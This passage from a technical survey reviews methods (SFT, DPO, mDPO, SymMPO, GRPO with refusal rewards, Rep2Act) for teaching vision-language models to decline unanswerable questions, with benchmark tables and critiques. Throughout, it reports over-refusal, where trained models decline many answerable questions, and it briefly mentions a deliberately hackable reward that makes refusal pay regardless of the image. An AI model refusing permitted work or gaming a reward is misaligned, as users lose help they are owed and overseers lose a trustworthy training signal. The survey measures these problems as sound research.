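| VQAv2-IDK questions declined | 2.8% | not reported | 81.4% | 70.6% |
| BeyondVisQA questions declined | 25.5% | 56.0% | 75.3% | 67.8% |
| A-OKVQA, correct | 78.6% | 74.3% | 55.5% | 72.2% |
| A-OKVQA, declined | 0% | 3.5% | 36.2% | 17.6% |
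| GQA, correct | 59.7% | 59.4% | 50.5% | 60.4% |
| GQA, declined | 0% | 2.8% | 23.9% | 13.0% |
| MMMU, correct | 34.7% | 34.2% | 15.2% | 19.7% |
| MMMU, declined | 0% | 1.7% | 69.7% | 56.7% |

The first three tests contain questions that the image doesn't answer. For VQAv2-IDK, Wang, Zhu and colleagues dropped every question on which only one annotator expressed doubt, which removes cases like the female bird. The figures are therefore fairly good evidence that the model learned to decline when a picture lacks the answer, and the VizWiz photographs came from a source outside the training data.

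The baseline column shows that most of the accuracy lost on A-OKVQA came with the model-specific labels, which are refusals for questions the model had got wrong. Training the model to decline only the generated questions more than doubled refusals on BeyondVisQA and lowered A-OKVQA accuracy by about four points. Adding the model-specific labels raised refusals on BeyondVisQA by another 19 points but lowered A-OKVQA accuracy by another 19.

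Weighted DPO recovered much of that loss. On A-OKVQA, InBoL's SFT reduced errors by 13.2 points and correct answers by 23.1 points, while weighted DPO reduced errors by 11.3 points and correct answers by only 6.3. If a correct answer scores 1 and a refusal scores 0, the SFT model outscores the untrained model when the penalty for an error is more than 1.75, but it outscores the DPO model only when the penalty is more than about 9. On GQA, which asks about objects and their relations in photographs, weighted DPO lost no accuracy, and its refusals replaced errors.

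On MMMU, SFT raised the trust score from −30.6 to 0.1, but random refusals would have produced most of that gain. The SFT model declined 69.7% of the questions. If the untrained model had declined the same share at random, its score would have risen to −9.3, about 70% of the improvement. The rest came from the SFT model's choice of which questions to decline, as it was right on 50% of those it answered, compared with 35% before training. Despite its higher trust score, a model that declines this often may be of little use to a student who wants help with college-level problems.

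On both the 1,000 test questions and A-OKVQA, the trained models declined low-confidence questions more often than high-confidence ones. They were also right more often when they answered, even among questions of equal confidence. Wang, Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that the training helps the model use what it knows. But selective refusal could produce the same pattern without that improvement, because dropping the answers most likely to be wrong raises the accuracy of the rest.

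They also tested whether the model's internal state distinguishes a gap in the image from a gap in its own knowledge. A small classifier using the state at the first output token separated the two with high accuracy. However, this result may reflect where the questions came from. One group came largely from GPT-4o or from mismatched images and the other from ordinary datasets, so the classifier could have relied on a question's style or an obvious mismatch. The model's stock refusals also don't include any of this information, so the user can't tell which kind of gap led to the refusal.

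Net accuracy can also hide how many individual answers change. In *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers*, Zhang (2026) first trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to answer MM-UPD questions and then fine-tuned it to decline the unanswerable ones. Correct refusals rose from 54.6% to 87.5%. On 5,626 answerable questions, the model lost 140 previously correct answers and corrected 33 errors. Accuracy fell by a net 1.9 points, but a user who relied on the earlier model would encounter all 140 losses. On a separate set of 912 answerable questions, the same model lost four correct answers and corrected five errors, so the rate of loss may depend heavily on the images. Zhang's refusals don't come from sampling. MM-UPD also displayed a "none of the above" option, which makes the task easier than InBoL's open questions.

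### Visual-Idk and clear pictures of unfamiliar things

Song, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Delineating Knowledge Boundaries for Honest Large Vision-Language Models*, narrowed the problem to things that a model can see but doesn't know. Their dataset, Visual-Idk, draws on InfoSeek, a set of questions about rare species, buildings and other subjects that need encyclopedic knowledge. They used a Qwen2.5-VL model to keep only questions with a clear image and a precise answer that couldn't be read directly from the image. This makes a wrong answer more likely to come from missing knowledge than from misreading the image.

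They drew ten replies per question from LLaVA-1.5 and used the single cut at 0.7 to divide the questions into known and unknown, with no middle band. About 60% of the 20,000 training and 3,000 test questions were known and 40% were unknown. For a known question, the preferred reply was the correct answer and the rejected reply was a refusal. For an unknown question, the preferred reply was a refusal and the rejected reply was the wrong answer that the model had given with the most confidence.

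After a round of SFT, they compared DPO with two methods that need no reference model. CPO (contrastive preference optimization) contrasts the two replies directly and keeps the model close to the preferred ones. ORPO adds a comparison of odds to the ordinary SFT loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\log \frac{\text{odds}(y_w)}{\text{odds}(y_l)}\right), \qquad \text{odds}(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{1 - \pi_\theta(y)}$$

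Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\lambda$ is the weight of the comparison. The SFT term raises the preferred reply's probability, which can fall under DPO alone.

The main measure is the *truthful rate*, the share of all questions that the model either answers correctly or declines when the label is "unknown". Like the decision utility in *Lost in Contrast*, it gives a supported refusal as much credit as a correct answer. A model that always declines would score 40%. In the zero-shot condition (direct answering), the 7B model got only the image and the question. In the few-shot condition, it also got an instruction to admit ignorance and two worked examples, one of them a refusal.

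| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Zero-shot: correct | Unknown and declined | Truthful | Few-shot: correct | Unknown and declined | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 45.8% | 1.8% | 47.6% | 45.5% | 12.4% | 57.9% |
| SFT | 34.4% | 32.7% | 67.1% | 27.6% | 36.8% | 64.4% |
| DPO | 51.9% | 5.5% | 57.4% | 45.3% | 17.8% | 63.1% |
| CPO | 44.4% | 13.9% | 58.3% | 42.8% | 24.5% | 67.3% |
| ORPO | 45.9% | 14.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% | 26.5% | 66.5% |

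CPO achieved the paper's headline improvement, from 57.9% to 67.3%, in the few-shot condition. The few-shot prompt alone had already raised the untrained model from 47.6% to 57.9%. With no hint in the prompt, CPO reached only 58.3%, and SFT had the highest truthful rate by a wide margin. But SFT also reduced the model's correct answers by 11.4 percentage points, a quarter of those it had given before.

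SFT beat ORPO in the zero-shot condition for the 7B model, and it did worse with few-shot prompting than without it. Song and colleagues nevertheless describe ORPO as the leading zero-shot method for that model and say that few-shot prompting improved every method. For the 13B model, ORPO had the best few-shot result, 76.6% compared with 69.4% for the untrained model, while SFT fell to 67.3%.

Which method is better depends on the kinds of errors each makes, but the truthful rate doesn't distinguish wrong answers from refusals of questions the model could answer correctly. In the zero-shot condition, 32.9% of the SFT model's replies earned no credit, some because they were wrong and others because the model refused a question it could answer correctly. SFT would suit a user who can't check the answers far better if most of these replies were refusals than if most were wrong answers. Reporting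 the false abstention rate would have shown which was more common.

DPO's low refusal rate is striking because it started from the SFT model, which already declined about four-fifths of the unknown questions. The preference pairs may explain this, because a refusal is the rejected reply for the 60% of questions that are known and the preferred reply for the other 40%. A model that ignored the input could therefore reduce the DPO loss by making refusals less likely for every question. InBoL's pairs also favor answering over refusing, since about half of its questions at that stage were known, and its model, too, declined less often after DPO than after SFT. Nobody has tested this explanation by changing the proportions in Visual-Idk.

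The labels may also be unreliable. Sampling put 60% of the test questions in the known group, but the untrained model answered only 45.8% of all the questions correctly in the zero-shot condition, so at least 14.2% were labeled "known" and answered wrongly. Some of these had probably reached seven correct replies by luck. Song and colleagues also sampled at a high temperature, which makes replies more varied, but tested the model on its single most probable reply at each step. Differences in judging could add to the gap.

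The models kept some of this behaviour on ScienceQA, where half of the test questions were unknown. With few-shot prompts, the truthful rate rose from 56.1% for the untrained 7B model to 63.8% for ORPO. Only DPO raised the share of correct answers, from 30.3% to 33.9%, but it hardly changed the share of justified refusals.

Song and colleagues also tested the models on blurred and obscured photographs from VizWiz and medical images from PMC-VQA, counting only refusals as truthful. On the VizWiz photographs, the SFT model declined 95.6% of the questions and the DPO model 82.8%, compared with 84.3% for the untrained model with a prompt. Most of the effect therefore came from the prompt. Without such a prompt, an untrained LLaVA-1.5-7B declined only 9.0% of VizWiz's unanswerable questions in InBoL's test.

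CPO had the highest score on the medical images, at 93.9%, and DPO again did worse than the prompted baseline. But the PMC-VQA questions have answers, and the test counts every answer as a hallucination, even a correct one. A model that declined every medical question would score 100%. The test shows that a general model becomes cautious with unfamiliar images, which may be desirable, but not that it can tell which medical questions it can't answer.

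Song and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to "I don't know." as a reply to each test question, to find out whether ORPO had taught it more than a stock phrase. The average log-probability rose from −0.80 to −0.63 for unknown questions and from −0.88 to −0.76 for known ones. They call the gap between the two groups after training proof that the model has internalised its knowledge boundaries. But the gap existed before training and grew only from 0.08 to 0.13, while the reply became more likely for both groups. The averages also don't measure how well the model separates individual known questions from unknown ones.

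Visual-Idk is indirect evidence at best for questions about missing objects and hidden details, because its filter removed the unclear pictures. All its results come from a 2023 model and may not hold for newer models that contain more knowledge and decline to answer in different ways.

### Varying the image instead of the reply

All the pairs so far compare two replies to the same image. A model trained to prefer "I see no eggs in this refrigerator" to "There are six eggs" could therefore learn to deny seeing eggs whenever someone asks about them.

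In *mDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small open model, on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once without. The two versions scored about the same on MMHalBench, which tests for hallucination in answers to questions about photographs. DPO had apparently taught the model which wording to prefer but little about when the picture supports it.

Their remedy, *conditional preference optimization*, keeps the reply fixed and varies the image. Write $s(y \mid m)$ for the same log-probability gap as before, now given image $m$. With the original image $m_w$ and a less suitable image $m_l$, the loss is

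$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{image}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y_w \mid m_w) - s(y_w \mid m_l))\big)$$

For the question about the strawberries, $y_w$ could be "a small bag of baby carrots", with $m_w$ the full photograph and $m_l$ a crop without the carrots. If the model ignores the image, both terms are equal and the loss stays at 0.69, so training can lower it only by making the reply's probability depend on the image.

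The full method, mDPO, adds this loss to ordinary DPO, along with an *anchor* that penalises any drop in the preferred reply's probability. On MMHalBench, which scores replies from 0 to 6, Bunny's score rose from 2.11 to 2.28 with DPO and to 2.96 with mDPO. Without the image loss, mDPO scored only 2.36, so most of the improvement came from varying the image.

The largest gain was on questions with a false premise, where Bunny scored 0.83 before training, 1.50 after DPO and 4.17 after mDPO. This is the most relevant result for abstention, but it rests on very few questions (the scores are consistent with about 12), and GPT-4 did the grading. Bunny's score on questions about attributes fell from 3.92 to 3.08. On AMBER, the share of its descriptions with a hallucination fell from 64.9% to 37.7%, but the share of objects actually present that it mentioned also fell, from 75.6% to 67.4%. LLaVA-1.5-7B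 improved less, but its coverage did not drop.

Random crops in the 0–20% range worked best as rejected images. With them, Bunny's descriptions contained invented objects 27.0% of the time on another test, Object HalBench. With unrelated images, the figure was 40.7%, probably because the model could reject them without using the image's details.

Random cropping ignores where the evidence is, though, and it works better for answers than for refusals. A crop of the refrigerator photograph contains no eggs either, so "I see no eggs" is still true. The image loss would make that reply less likely for the crop anyway, teaching the model to avoid a correct statement. For a refusal, the rejected image has to contain what the original lacks, in this case eggs in the refrigerator.

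Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Symmetrical Visual Contrastive Optimization*, object to crops and added noise for another reason. A model can learn to recognise and reject a damaged picture without comparing its content with the reply. They instead used pairs of nearly identical images, each with its own correct reply, and treated each image as the preferred one for its reply. Their training set has more than 11,000 pairs that differ in an object, attribute, count or position. They kept pairs that CLIP, the kind of encoder the language model relies on, encodes similarly but a second, vision-only network encodes differently.

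*Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds a mathematical objection to mDPO. The part of the reward that depends only on the input cancels in ordinary DPO, but it does not cancel when the two images differ, and the mDPO loss leaves it out anyway. The loss is therefore a heuristic, though it may still work well.

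Their method, SymMPO, restores the cancellation by comparing two replies for each image. Let $y$ be correct for image $m$ and $y'$ for a similar image $m'$. The central part of the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y \mid m) - s(y' \mid m))\big) - \log \sigma\big(\beta\,(s(y' \mid m') - s(y \mid m'))\big)$$

If $m$ shows the refrigerator without eggs and $m'$ shows one with six, then $y$ is "I see no eggs in this refrigerator" and $y'$ is "There are six eggs". A model that ignores the image can't improve on the starting loss of 1.39, because lowering the loss on one picture raises it by more on the other. The same design works for an unreadable label paired with a readable one, so it is well suited to teaching a model when to decline.

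Liu, Song and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B with all three methods on the same data:

| Measure | DPO | mDPO | SymMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMHalBench score (higher is better) | 2.44 | 2.71 | 2.89 |
| AMBER, accuracy on questions | 71.3% | 80.6% | 82.6% |
| Object HalBench, replies with a hallucination | 12.9% | 19.9% | 19.5% |

Varying the image helped with questions but not with detailed descriptions, where plain DPO did best. In the original mDPO experiments, the order on Object HalBench was reversed. Liu, Song and colleagues suspect that their training data was responsible, because it relied on automatic captions that often missed fine details. The advantage of image pairs evidently depends on the data as well as on the loss.

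These experiments measured hallucination in general and didn't count refusals of answerable questions. Results were less encouraging in the closest direct test of abstention, by Chandu and colleagues, where DPO on their matched pairs did worse than SFT. A fair comparison would require training one recent model on matched pairs separately with SFT, DPO and a symmetric loss, then reporting both abstention recall and the false abstention rate.

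Building the pairs is no longer a major obstacle. For a different training method, *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) used an image-editing model to make a wrong answer option true through one local change to the picture. It counted 4,396 of 5,079 edits as successful, and the run took about 17 hours and cost about 643 yuan. Editing can leave traces, as it did in the test sets, so some edits should add the object and others remove it. Charts are easier still because they can be redrawn from altered numbers. *Learning More from Less* (2026) combined text pairs with image pairs on altered charts and found that such data also worked with mDPO and the objective of Wu and colleagues.

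Blank images need separate treatment. SymMPO did worse than mDPO when the contrasting image was entirely black, which Liu, Song and colleagues attribute to the lack of a meaningful reply to pair with it. But "the image is black" would be a meaningful reply. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) adds replies of that kind as training targets, because comparing images can't by itself teach a model what to say when there is nothing to see.

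## Reinforcement learning with a reward for declining

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and direct preference optimization (DPO) train a model on replies prepared in advance. In *reinforcement learning*, the model writes its own replies during training, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Developers use it mainly to improve reasoning on problems with checkable answers, and the usual score gives no credit for declining to answer. *Vision-G1* (2025), for example, trained Qwen2.5-VL with a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one.

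As with plain accuracy, any guess then scores higher on average than a refusal. If a guess at the yogurt's flavour has a 10% chance of being right, it earns 0.1 on average, while "I cannot make out the flavour" earns nothing. *Vision-G1* also kept the vision encoder frozen, so its training couldn't make small lettering clearer to the language model, and guessing was the only way to earn a reward when the encoder had lost a label.

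Language priors make such guesses more likely to be rewarded. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning without visual information, then tested them with images. The models still improved roughly half as much as those trained with real images at 3B parameters, and nearly four fifths as much at 7B. In *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) show one example of a trained model answering wrongly with the image and correctly without it.

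It is harder to establish whether this training makes vision-language models decline less often. QVQ-72B-Preview, a visual reasoning model, had the lowest refusal rate on MoHoBench, but it differs from the other models tested in many ways besides its training. A controlled test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, as researchers have done with text.

### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

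The simplest remedy is a *three-valued reward*, such as 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a refusal and −1 for an error. Most of the experiments below combine a reward for declining with *group-relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which compares several replies to the same question. The model samples $G$ replies, often eight, and each reply's reward $r_i$ becomes an *advantage*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

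Training raises the probability of replies with a positive advantage and lowers that of replies with a negative one. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\right]$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the reply's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that sampled it. Clipping removes the incentive to move this ratio far from 1 in one update, and the last term penalises drift from a reference model.

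Suppose the question is "What brand is the blueberry yogurt?" The table gives the advantages for two groups of eight replies, where each group contains one refusal.

| Reward (right, declined, wrong) | Replies in the group | Right | Declined | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 2 right, 1 declined, 5 wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 1, 0, −1 | 2 right, 1 declined, 5 wrong | +1.60 | +0.44 | −0.73 |
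| 1, 0, −1 | 6 right, 1 declined, 1 wrong | +0.54 | −0.90 | −2.33 |

With the correctness reward, training suppresses a refusal as strongly as it suppresses a wrong brand name. With the three-valued reward, training encourages a refusal when its reward exceeds the group's average, which happens when wrong answers outnumber right ones, and discourages it when the reverse is true. The threshold for answering is therefore 0.5, as before.

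This reward needs no label for whether the image contains the answer. If the training set has such labels, the reward can use them:

| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The image has the answer | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| The image lacks the answer | not possible | 0 | 1 |

Under the label-based version, a model that doesn't recognise Fage should guess a brand instead of declining, because a wrong answer loses no points and a refusal loses one. If a model is right half the time on answerable questions, declining earns more on average only when the model estimates a chance above 60% that the question is unanswerable. *CARGO-VL* (2026) favours guessing even more. When a question is answerable, even a wrong answer earns at least 1 point for the attempt, and a refusal earns nothing. Such rewards train a model to decline when the evidence is missing, but not when the evidence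 is there and the model doesn't know the answer.

Badly chosen reward values can also make refusal the best reply regardless of the image. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately built such a reward for safety refusals. On ambiguous items, a refusal earned 2.0 and any other reply earned 0.5, whatever the image showed.

### When no sample declines

GRPO can reward a refusal only if the model produces one. Suppose a model is asked what is written on a birthday cake when the writing is not visible, and it declines 10% of the time. The chance that none of eight samples declines is $0.9^8$, or about 43%. In that case, all eight replies make up an inscription and get the same penalty, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing about declining from that group, however large the penalty is.

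If a model declines in 10% of its replies, 43% of groups of eight replies contain no refusal. At a 1% refusal rate, 92% contain none. Sampling 32 replies per group takes four times as much sampling compute and lowers the 43% to 3%, but it still leaves 72% of groups without a refusal at the 1% rate.

A larger reward for declining doesn't help either. If one of eight replies declines and the other seven describe made-up icing, the advantage of the reply that declines is 2.65 whether its reward is 0.1 or 10, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap between rewards. On such questions, progress depends on how often the sampled replies decline.

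Developers therefore often begin with a *supervised warm-up*, a short round of SFT on examples that include refusals. If the warm-up raises the refusal rate to 30%, only 6% of groups contain no refusals. However, the warm-up can teach the model to decline too often, which reinforcement learning then has to correct.

### An experiment with absent objects

Yang, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested these ideas on images in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No*. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to draw a box around an object described in words, or to reply "There are none" if nothing in the image matched. Half of the 2,000 training descriptions matched nothing in their images. Every prompt included "There are none" as an allowed reply, so this was not direct answering.

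Their method, RC-GRPO, uses the label-based reward above and counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one enough. If none of the eight samples declines, it forces the model to generate a refusal and includes it in the group. It also halves the advantages on absent-object items, because declining is easier to learn than drawing an accurate box. The final column below is calculated from the first two and shows what the overall score would be if half the descriptions matched nothing, rather than a quarter as in the test.

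| Training | Present objects located | Absent objects declined | Overall, a quarter absent | Overall, half absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.6% | 5.3% | 56.4% | 39.5% |
| SFT | 30.1% | 95.4% | 46.4% | 62.8% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 47.7% | 89.7% | 58.2% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 56.9% | 80.0% | 62.5% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 60.9% | 74.8% | 64.3% | 67.9% |
| RC-GRPO | 69.6% | 61.1% | 67.4% | 65.4% |

The SFT warm-up more than halved the share of objects located, and the GRPO that followed recovered only part of the loss. RC-GRPO kept most of the model's original ability but made fewer correct refusals. The ranking by overall score depends on how many objects are absent, though Yang and colleagues call a higher score strictly better. Plain GRPO beats RC-GRPO when absent objects make up more than about 40% of the test.

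Yang and colleagues also say that plain GRPO stalls because the untrained model almost never declines, yet plain GRPO reached a refusal rate of 80%. The untrained model declined 5.3% of absent objects. If every absent object had that chance of being declined, about 35% of the groups of sampled responses would have contained a refusal, which was apparently enough for training to begin increasing refusals. Forcing refusals made little difference in the first stage of RC-GRPO, which located 69.0% of present objects and declined 59.5% of absent ones with forcing, compared with 68.0% and 58.4% without it. Training on 5,000 items instead of 2,000 changed those two figures by five and ten points, so a one-point difference may be noise.

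The weight on absent-object items mattered far more. Raising it from 0.2 to full weight increased the share of absent objects the model declined from 19.6% to 74.5%, but reduced the share of present objects it located from 73.6% to 60.9%. This weight works where a larger reward would not because it applies after the division by the standard deviation.

Reinforcement learning had a clearer advantage on unfamiliar data. On the validation part of gRefCOCO, another set of descriptions, the SFT model declined to box only 12.8% of absent objects, compared with 95.4% on the original test, while the RC-GRPO model declined to box 71.5%. Learning to withhold a box did not noticeably improve the RC-GRPO model's accuracy on POPE, which tests whether a model can say if an object is present (83.6% before training and 83.7% after).

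A second stage of RC-GRPO rewarded explanations. A correct refusal earned 0.2, plus 0.5 for mentioning the wrong part of the description and 0.3 for mentioning what the picture showed instead. If the description put the milk behind the yogurt when it was in front, the reply had to contain both "behind" and "in front of" to earn the full point. A model could learn to produce such wording by formula, but human raters found the RC-GRPO model's explanations more faithful to the image than the SFT model's (3.71 against 2.90 out of 5).

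Rewarding a model for declining can make it worse at locating objects that are present, depending on the starting model. Qwen3-VL-4B already declined to locate 58.3% of absent objects before training, and RC-GRPO raised this to 71.3% with no apparent loss in locating present ones. For MiniCPM-V-4.6, the rate rose from 1.0% to 53.8%, but the share of present objects it located fell from 61.8% to 52.8%.

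The main evidence from images concerns bounding boxes. Zhu et al. and Suresh et al. compared training methods on open-ended unanswerable visual questions, but only supervised fine-tuning and preference methods. How far a reward for declining would teach a vision-language model to write "I see no birthday cake" unprompted must therefore be inferred mostly from text-only models.

### Text-only evidence on correctness rewards

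*AbstentionBench* tested the published checkpoints from each training stage of Tülu 3, a text-only model series, starting with the version built on Llama 3.1 8B. Abstention recall mostly rose during SFT and DPO, then fell in the final stage, which rewarded checkable answers to mathematics and instruction-following tasks. Results at 70B were consistent with this. The final stage used PPO, an older relative of GRPO that does not compare answers within a group, so the fall is not specific to methods that do.

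The benchmark's better-known result is that abstention fell by an average of 24% after reasoning training. This figure compares two models, DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B and s1.1 32B, with the models they were built from. Both learned by imitating written-out reasoning, so the figure does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning itself. Letting s1.1 reason for longer improved its accuracy, but its abstention stayed level or fell.

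### Varying the reward for declining in text

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (January 2026) trained two text-only models with GRPO on medical exam questions that offered four answers and "I don't know". A right answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, and they varied the reward for declining.

| Reward for declining | Granite 2B: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen-3 4B: right | Wrong | Declined |
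|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| −0.5 | 49.1% | 50.8% | 0% | 60.6% | 39.3% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% | 60.0% | 33.3% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |

When the reward for declining is −0.5, answering has a higher expected reward than declining whenever the chance of being right exceeds 25%, the accuracy of random guessing among four options. Neither model declined to answer any question.

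When the reward for declining was 0.3, the smaller model declined every question. Without the option to decline, it had been right 46.8% of the time, for an average reward of −0.06 per question, so declining every time was a large improvement. Once all eight samples for a question decline, their rewards are equal and GRPO has no signal to make the model answer again. The larger model had been right 67.5% of the time, for an average reward of 0.35, and it kept answering, so whether a given reward works can depend on the model's accuracy.

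At 0.3, even the larger model lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Every question had an answer, so the test measured whether models decline questions they would otherwise get wrong, not whether they detect missing evidence.

The exploration problem appeared on open-ended mathematics. The untrained Granite model declined 0.03% of the questions, so 99.8% of groups of eight sampled answers would contain no refusal. After GRPO with a reward of −0.25 for declining, the model answered 66% of the questions correctly and 34% incorrectly, and declined none. Another run used a reward of −0.5 and added a warm-up that replaced a random 30% of the target answers with "I don't know". That model declined 39% of the questions, answered 35% correctly and got 26% wrong. Compared with GRPO alone, its share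 of correct answers was 31 points lower and its share of errors 8 points lower.

### Rewarding the explanation

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained the text-only model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a warm-up and then GRPO. They used the label-based reward but split the point for a correct refusal into 0.3 for declining and 0.7 if a small verifier model accepted the explanation of what was missing. About 30% of the questions in the GRPO stage were unanswerable.

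| Training | Answerable: right | Answerable: declined | Unanswerable: declined | Declined with a correct explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Abstain-R1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| Without the warm-up | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| Without GRPO | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |
| No penalty for needless refusals | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |

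Accuracy rose along with abstention, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that the method preserves ordinary performance. But the model reached 67.5% accuracy when given the same training without unanswerable questions, so learning to decline reduced the potential gain by about ten points. Removing the penalty for needless refusals made such refusals nearly twice as common.

The warm-up was barely necessary for refusals here, probably because the untrained model already produced some. It mattered for the explanations, which are much harder to produce by chance. A version for images would need a reference explanation for each question, such as "the label faces the wall", and a verifier that could distinguish it from a different explanation, such as "the label is blurred".

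Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, report a smaller drop in accuracy with larger text-only models. They used GRPO with the label-based reward on mostly mathematical problems, some of which lacked a necessary condition. Abstention on questions with missing information rose from 18.6% to 52.7% for a 14B model and from 21.1% to 63.6% for a 30B model. Accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 90.3% for the 14B model and from 97.5% to 96.1% for the 30B model.

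Prompting the untrained models to check first whether anything was missing worked about as well, with abstention rates of 52.7% and 65.8%, although it reduced accuracy slightly more. Training is easier to justify when users ask questions without such a prompt, but this condition has not yet been tested with images.

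## Training an explicit decision to answer or decline

Prompting a model to check for missing evidence also changes its behaviour with images. He and Chen asked eleven models the VAD-R test questions using two prompts. The direct-answering prompt contained only the image and the question. The explicit-judgment prompt began "Based only on the image, can a viewer reliably answer the question?" and asked for a yes or no.

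| Model | Direct answering: unanswerable questions declined | Explicit judgment: unanswerable questions identified | Explicit judgment: answerable questions called unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.0% | 60.3% | 25.8% |
| InternVL3-8B | 8.6% | 81.5% | 25.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 13.3% | 68.0% | 18.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18.5% | 90.1% | 23.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% |
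| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% |
| Average of eight open models | 11.4% | 78.0% | 22.8% |
| Average of three closed models | 16.3% | 94.9% | 31.6% |

The higher recall came with more errors on answerable questions. In direct answering, the open models attempted all the answerable questions and the closed models attempted 98.0%. Under explicit judgment, the open models classified only 77.2% of those questions as answerable, and the closed models only 68.4%.

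If the models simply replied "no" more often, the last two columns would rise together, so the gap between them is a better guide to whether the models can tell the questions apart. The gap between the shares of unanswerable and answerable questions declined grew from 11 points in direct answering to 55 under explicit judgment for the open models, and from 14 to 63 for the closed models. The models therefore separated the two kinds of question much better when asked outright.

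### Reading answerability from hidden states

These results don't show whether the information is already in the model when it answers directly or arises only in response to the judgment prompt. To find out, He and Chen examined the model's *hidden states*, the vectors that each layer computes for each token. They recorded the states at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins.

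They then computed a *difference-of-means direction*. At a given layer, let $\mu_A$ be the average state for answerable training questions and $\mu_U$ the average for unanswerable ones. The direction is the line from one average to the other, scaled to length one:

$$\hat{d} = \frac{\mu_A - \mu_U}{\lVert \mu_A - \mu_U \rVert}$$

The score of a new question with state $h$ is its position along that line, measured from the midpoint $c$ between the averages and divided by the typical spread $\sigma$:

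$$z = \frac{(h - c) \cdot \hat{d}}{\sigma}$$

A positive score puts the question on the answerable side. For example, if the averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1), the direction would be (1, 0) and the midpoint (2, 1). A question at (1.4, 5) would fall on the unanswerable side because 1.4 is less than 2, and its second coordinate would not affect the score.

He and Chen took the direction from explicit-judgment prompts and applied it to states from direct answering. On 326 questions not used to calculate the direction, this gave an AUROC of 90.01% at layer 31 of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen answerable question scores higher than a randomly chosen unanswerable one, so guessing gives 50%. States from explicit judgment reached 91.95%. For the 7B model at layer 22, the AUROC was 93.98% with direct answering and 94.51% with explicit judgment.

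On VAD-R, a simple calculation can largely separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones before the model has written anything and without a hint in the prompt. But AUROC measures only how well a score ranks questions, regardless of the cut-off, so a model can contain an excellent score and still answer every question.

A signal that can be read from the model's internal state also may not influence its reply. To test this, He and Chen added a term to supervised fine-tuning (SFT) that pulled each direct-answering score towards the score from explicit judgment. The share of correct decisions rose from 76.67% to 77.33%, a gain of two questions in 300. They found that switching prompts moves the average state mostly at right angles to the answerability direction (a distance of 91.09 at the final layer, compared with 10.33 along it), so matching the scores leaves most of the difference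 between the two prompts in place. The extra term had a weight of only 0.1, and a larger weight might have had more effect.

### Rep2Act, a decision before the reply

He and Chen's own method, Rep2Act, trains the model to write its decision down. Every output starts with one letter, A for answerable or U for unanswerable, followed by a short rationale and then the reply. The user still supplies only an image and a question. Training and use involve five components:

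1. **Decision token.** Ordinary SFT teaches the model to produce the correct letter, a rationale and a reply, in that order. Because the letter comes first, the model generates everything else with the decision already in view.
2. **Routing head.** A small classifier reads the hidden states at the end of the prompt, averaged over the later layers (25 to 35 in the 3B model), and estimates the probability that the question is answerable.
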